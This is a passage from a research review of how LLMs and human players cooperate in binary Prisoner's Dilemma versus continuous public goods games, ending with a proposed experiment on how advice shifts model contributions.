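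All nine models cooperated less in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in the public goods game, where the researchers measured cooperation by the share contributed. The researchers suggest two explanations. The public goods game allows partial contributions, which count towards the average. The Prisoner's Dilemma prompt also has to spell out every action and its outcome, which may make defection look like a legitimate option.

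To test the first explanation, they recounted the public goods results so that only full contributions counted as cooperation. GPT-4o's score dropped markedly because it often gave only part of its endowment. The scores of Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-R1 hardly changed, because these models mostly gave everything or nothing even when they could choose an amount. For those two models, partial contributions therefore can't explain much of the difference between the games.

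The recount probably exaggerates the role of partial contributions in GPT-4o. A player that gives 90% when it can choose any amount would probably give everything if the only alternative were giving nothing, yet the recount treats that contribution as a failure to cooperate. Counting every contribution above half as cooperation would be a better guess at what the player would do in a binary game.

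Backmann and colleagues also estimated how strongly each feature of the experiment was associated with a model's cooperation. They trained a statistical model to predict the cooperation scores, then scrambled one feature at a time to see how much worse the predictions became. The type of game accounted for 25.5% of the total importance in GPT-4o, 28.3% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 31.3% in DeepSeek-R1 and 52.5% in Llama-3.3-70B. Llama's higher percentage doesn't necessarily mean a stronger association, because all the features together explained only 26% of the variation in its scores, compared with 87% for DeepSeek-R1.

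These figures show that the type of game is associated with how much models cooperate, but they do not measure how easily that cooperation can be changed. Measuring that requires comparing the effect of the same influence in each game. The moral contexts raised cooperation in every model, for example from 20.1% to 68.1% in GPT-4o, but these averages combine the two games, so they do not allow this comparison.

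The effect of the opponent's behaviour is more informative. In the version about environmentally safe production, DeepSeek-R1 adjusted its contribution in the public goods game when its opponent always defected, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma it defected whatever the opponent did. The threshold model predicts this for a player far below the threshold, where influence changes a continuous contribution but not a binary choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cooperated more than DeepSeek-R1 in both games, responded strongly to a defecting opponent in both. These results count against the idea that a continuous choice is always harder to influence, but they cover only two models in one context, and an opponent's choices are not advice.

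Other comparisons between binary and continuous games change more than the type of choice. In an early experiment, Phelps and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 five roles in the binary Prisoner's Dilemma and in the dictator game, where it could choose an amount. The other player in a dictator game can't respond, so that could also explain any difference between the results. The model is also long obsolete, and an assigned role is a stronger influence than advice from a stranger. Li and Shirado's comparison of binary games with the dictator game has a similar problem, and their ordinary models gave away only about 50% in the dictator game, so their giving had less room to fall.

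### Human experiments on the number of options

Economists have run cleaner experiments with people, in which the conditions differ mainly in how many contribution amounts a player can choose from. None of them tests the effect of advice, but they do test the threshold model's assumption that players are equally inclined to contribute whether they have two options or many.

*Does the size of the action set matter for cooperation?* (Gangadharan and Nikiforakis, 2009) compared a linear public goods game with two options to one with ten. Groups of four cooperated more with two options. *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas* (Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2025) reports that the difference in that study appeared only in the early rounds, and that there was none in groups of two. It also reports that *An experimental study of finitely and infinitely repeated linear public goods games* (Lugovskyy,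 Puzzello and colleagues, 2017) found somewhat more cooperation with two options than with ten when the number of rounds was fixed.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann found a larger difference in their own experiment, a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which 142 participants, in groups of two to nine, could change their choices at any moment. Some participants could only cooperate or defect, and others set their level of cooperation with a slider. In the binary version, the average cooperation rate fell from 57% in pairs to 13% in groups of nine. With the slider, cooperation was much lower and hardly any groups reached full cooperation.

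The difference depends on group size. For the standard payoffs and a game of average length halfway through the session, the researchers' regression implies that the slider lowered cooperation by about 25 percentage points in pairs and 17 in groups of four. It implies almost no difference in groups of nine, which cooperated very little in either version. The researchers ran only three sessions of each version, with the binary ones first, so differences between the sessions could explain some of the gap.

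The researchers thought a slider might help players build trust gradually, each contributing a little more as the others did. But too few participants were willing to go first, and intermediate contributions seemed to escalate conflict. Players who can withhold a little may do so even if no one recommends it.

Heuer and Orland (2019), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, had also expected more options to increase cooperation. Their participants played a one-shot game with ten others at once. One group had to make the same choice towards all ten, while the other could cooperate with some and defect against the rest. The participants who could mix their choices cooperated less, even after the researchers accounted for how participants expected the others to act.

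However, extra options can also raise cooperation. *Choice Flexibility and Long-Run Cooperation* (Camera, Kim and Rojo Arjona, 2022) used a helping game in which one player gives up points so that another receives more, and the two then switch roles. In the binary version, the helper gave up either 6 points or nothing, and the recipient got 2.5 points for each point given up. In the flexible version, the helper could give up any amount from 0 to 6 in half-point steps. Among strangers in groups of twelve, average cooperation was 44% with two options and 58% with thirteen, but this difference could be due to chance ($p = 0.06$). Fixed pairs cooperated about equally often in both versions, at 81% and 83%.

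The extra options seem to have helped because some players who would otherwise have given nothing gave something. In the first round, the probability of giving nothing fell by about 20 percentage points, while the probability of giving the full amount did not change significantly. The improvement also depended on how much a partial effort achieved. Strangers' cooperation reached 62% when Camera and colleagues made small efforts more valuable, but it was 43%, no better than with two options, when only large efforts produced much benefit.

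Partial contributions are especially useful when the group has to reach a target. Suppose four players with 20 tokens each need a total of 48. If they can choose any amount, each can give 12. If they must give all or nothing, three have to give everything while the fourth gives nothing, and each player would rather be the fourth. *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions* (Cadsby and Maynes, 1999) found that people contributed significantly more in such a game when they could choose an amount.

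Ledyard's survey gave the impression that people generally contribute more when they can choose an amount. Later evidence is more mixed, and in ordinary public goods games most of it suggests that people contribute more when the choice is all or nothing. Removing the intermediate options can therefore change how much a player is inclined to give, as well as how that inclination becomes a choice. If an LLM is inclined to give 55% when it can choose any amount but 70% when it must give everything or nothing, the binary game moves it further from the threshold and makes it harder to manipulate than the threshold model predicts.

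### Other differences between the games

Comparisons of a Prisoner's Dilemma with a public goods game usually change group size as well as the number of options. Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton found in *Cooperation in small groups* that larger groups contributed more when the MPCR was low and less when it was high. At the high MPCR, groups of two cooperated most. A difference between a two-player binary game and a four-player continuous game could therefore come entirely from the number of players. Backmann and colleagues avoided this problem by using two players in both games.

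The payoffs often differ too. In a linear public goods game, a player gains the same amount from keeping tokens whatever the other players do. So a Prisoner's Dilemma is a binary version of that game only if defecting gains the same amount against a cooperator as against a defector. In the game Ye and colleagues used, defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector.

Backmann and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma about privacy departs further from this rule. A company that violates privacy alone gets 75% of the new users instead of half, but if both companies violate it, the market shrinks to 60 users. If the market normally has 100 users, a company gains 25 users by violating privacy when its rival respects it, but only 5 when its rival also violates it.

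Martínez-Martínez and Normann kept the payoffs for joint cooperation and joint defection the same but raised either the gain from defecting alone or the loss from cooperating alone. In the binary version, raising the gain lowered people's cooperation by about 12 percentage points, and raising the loss lowered it by about 9.

Familiarity with a game could be a bigger problem with models than with people. The Prisoner's Dilemma appears in many textbooks, articles and online discussions, which often explain that defection is the dominant strategy. A model may recognise the game and repeat the textbook answer, but work out a less familiar public goods game from its rules. Advice might then move the model less in the Prisoner's Dilemma because it already has an answer, rather than because it has only two options.

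The labels can have a similar effect. "Defect" sounds disloyal but is also the standard term for the choice that game theory recommends. "Contribute 0 tokens" has neither association. The experiment by Lugovskyy and colleagues suggests that people may cooperate more when researchers present a binary game as a contribution to a shared pool rather than as a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Finally, a continuous game may have fewer options than it appears to, because a model may give only round numbers, such as 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 tokens, or even just 0, 10 and 20. Rounding creates thresholds like the one in a binary choice, though there are more of them. Suppose a model rounds to the nearest 10. If advice lowers the amount it is inclined to give from 11 tokens to 8, it will give 10 both times and appear to resist the advice completely. If advice lowers that amount from 16 tokens to 14, its contribution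 will fall from 20 to 10.

### A test that changes only the options

A clean test would use one public goods game and change only which contributions the rules allow. For example, four players could each have 20 tokens, with a multiplier of 1.6. In one version they could contribute 0 or 20 tokens, in another 0, 10 or 20, in a third any multiple of 5 up to 20, and in a fourth any whole number up to 20. Every version would use the same name, neutral labels and worked examples, and the examples would include only contributions of 0 and 20, which all four versions allow.

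The version with three options is useful because models often give half, which is 10 tokens. If adding only the 10-token option changes the effect of advice as much as allowing every amount does, the change comes from having a single obvious compromise rather than from the freedom to choose any amount.

The advice must also be the same in each version. It can't recommend 5 tokens, because a player in the binary game couldn't follow that. A message such as "keep as many tokens as you can" or its opposite works in all four versions. Each model would play every version with each message and with no message, in separate conversations.

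The other players' behaviour should also be identical in every version. For example, the researcher could tell the model that two of the other players contributed 20 tokens and the third contributed nothing. All versions allow these contributions, whereas the binary one would not allow three contributions of 10 tokens.

The test should compare how much advice changes the average contribution in each game. If competitive advice lowers it by 15 points in the continuous game and by 40 in the binary game, the effect is 25 points smaller in the continuous game. Under the threshold model, this difference should be large for LLMs with an inclination somewhat above the threshold and should reverse for those near 0% or 100%. The test therefore needs LLMs with a wide range of baselines, because the conclusion from a single LLM could depend on which one was tested.

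The same data would also test the threshold model. If an agent cooperates in the binary game whenever it is inclined to give more than half, its binary cooperation rate should match the share of its continuous contributions above 10 tokens, both with and without advice. If the two rates differ before any advice, either the threshold isn't at half or removing the intermediate options changed the agent's inclination, as it seems to do in people.

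The binary version needs many more runs, because a choice between 0 and 20 gives less information than an amount does. If a model's continuous contributions have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a researcher needs about 22 runs with advice and 22 without to measure the effect of advice with a standard error of 3 points. In a binary game with cooperation near 50%, the same precision takes about 560 of each. The ten answers per condition that Kundu and colleagues collected are enough to detect a jump from never cooperating to always cooperating, but too few to detect a 15-point change in the cooperation rate.
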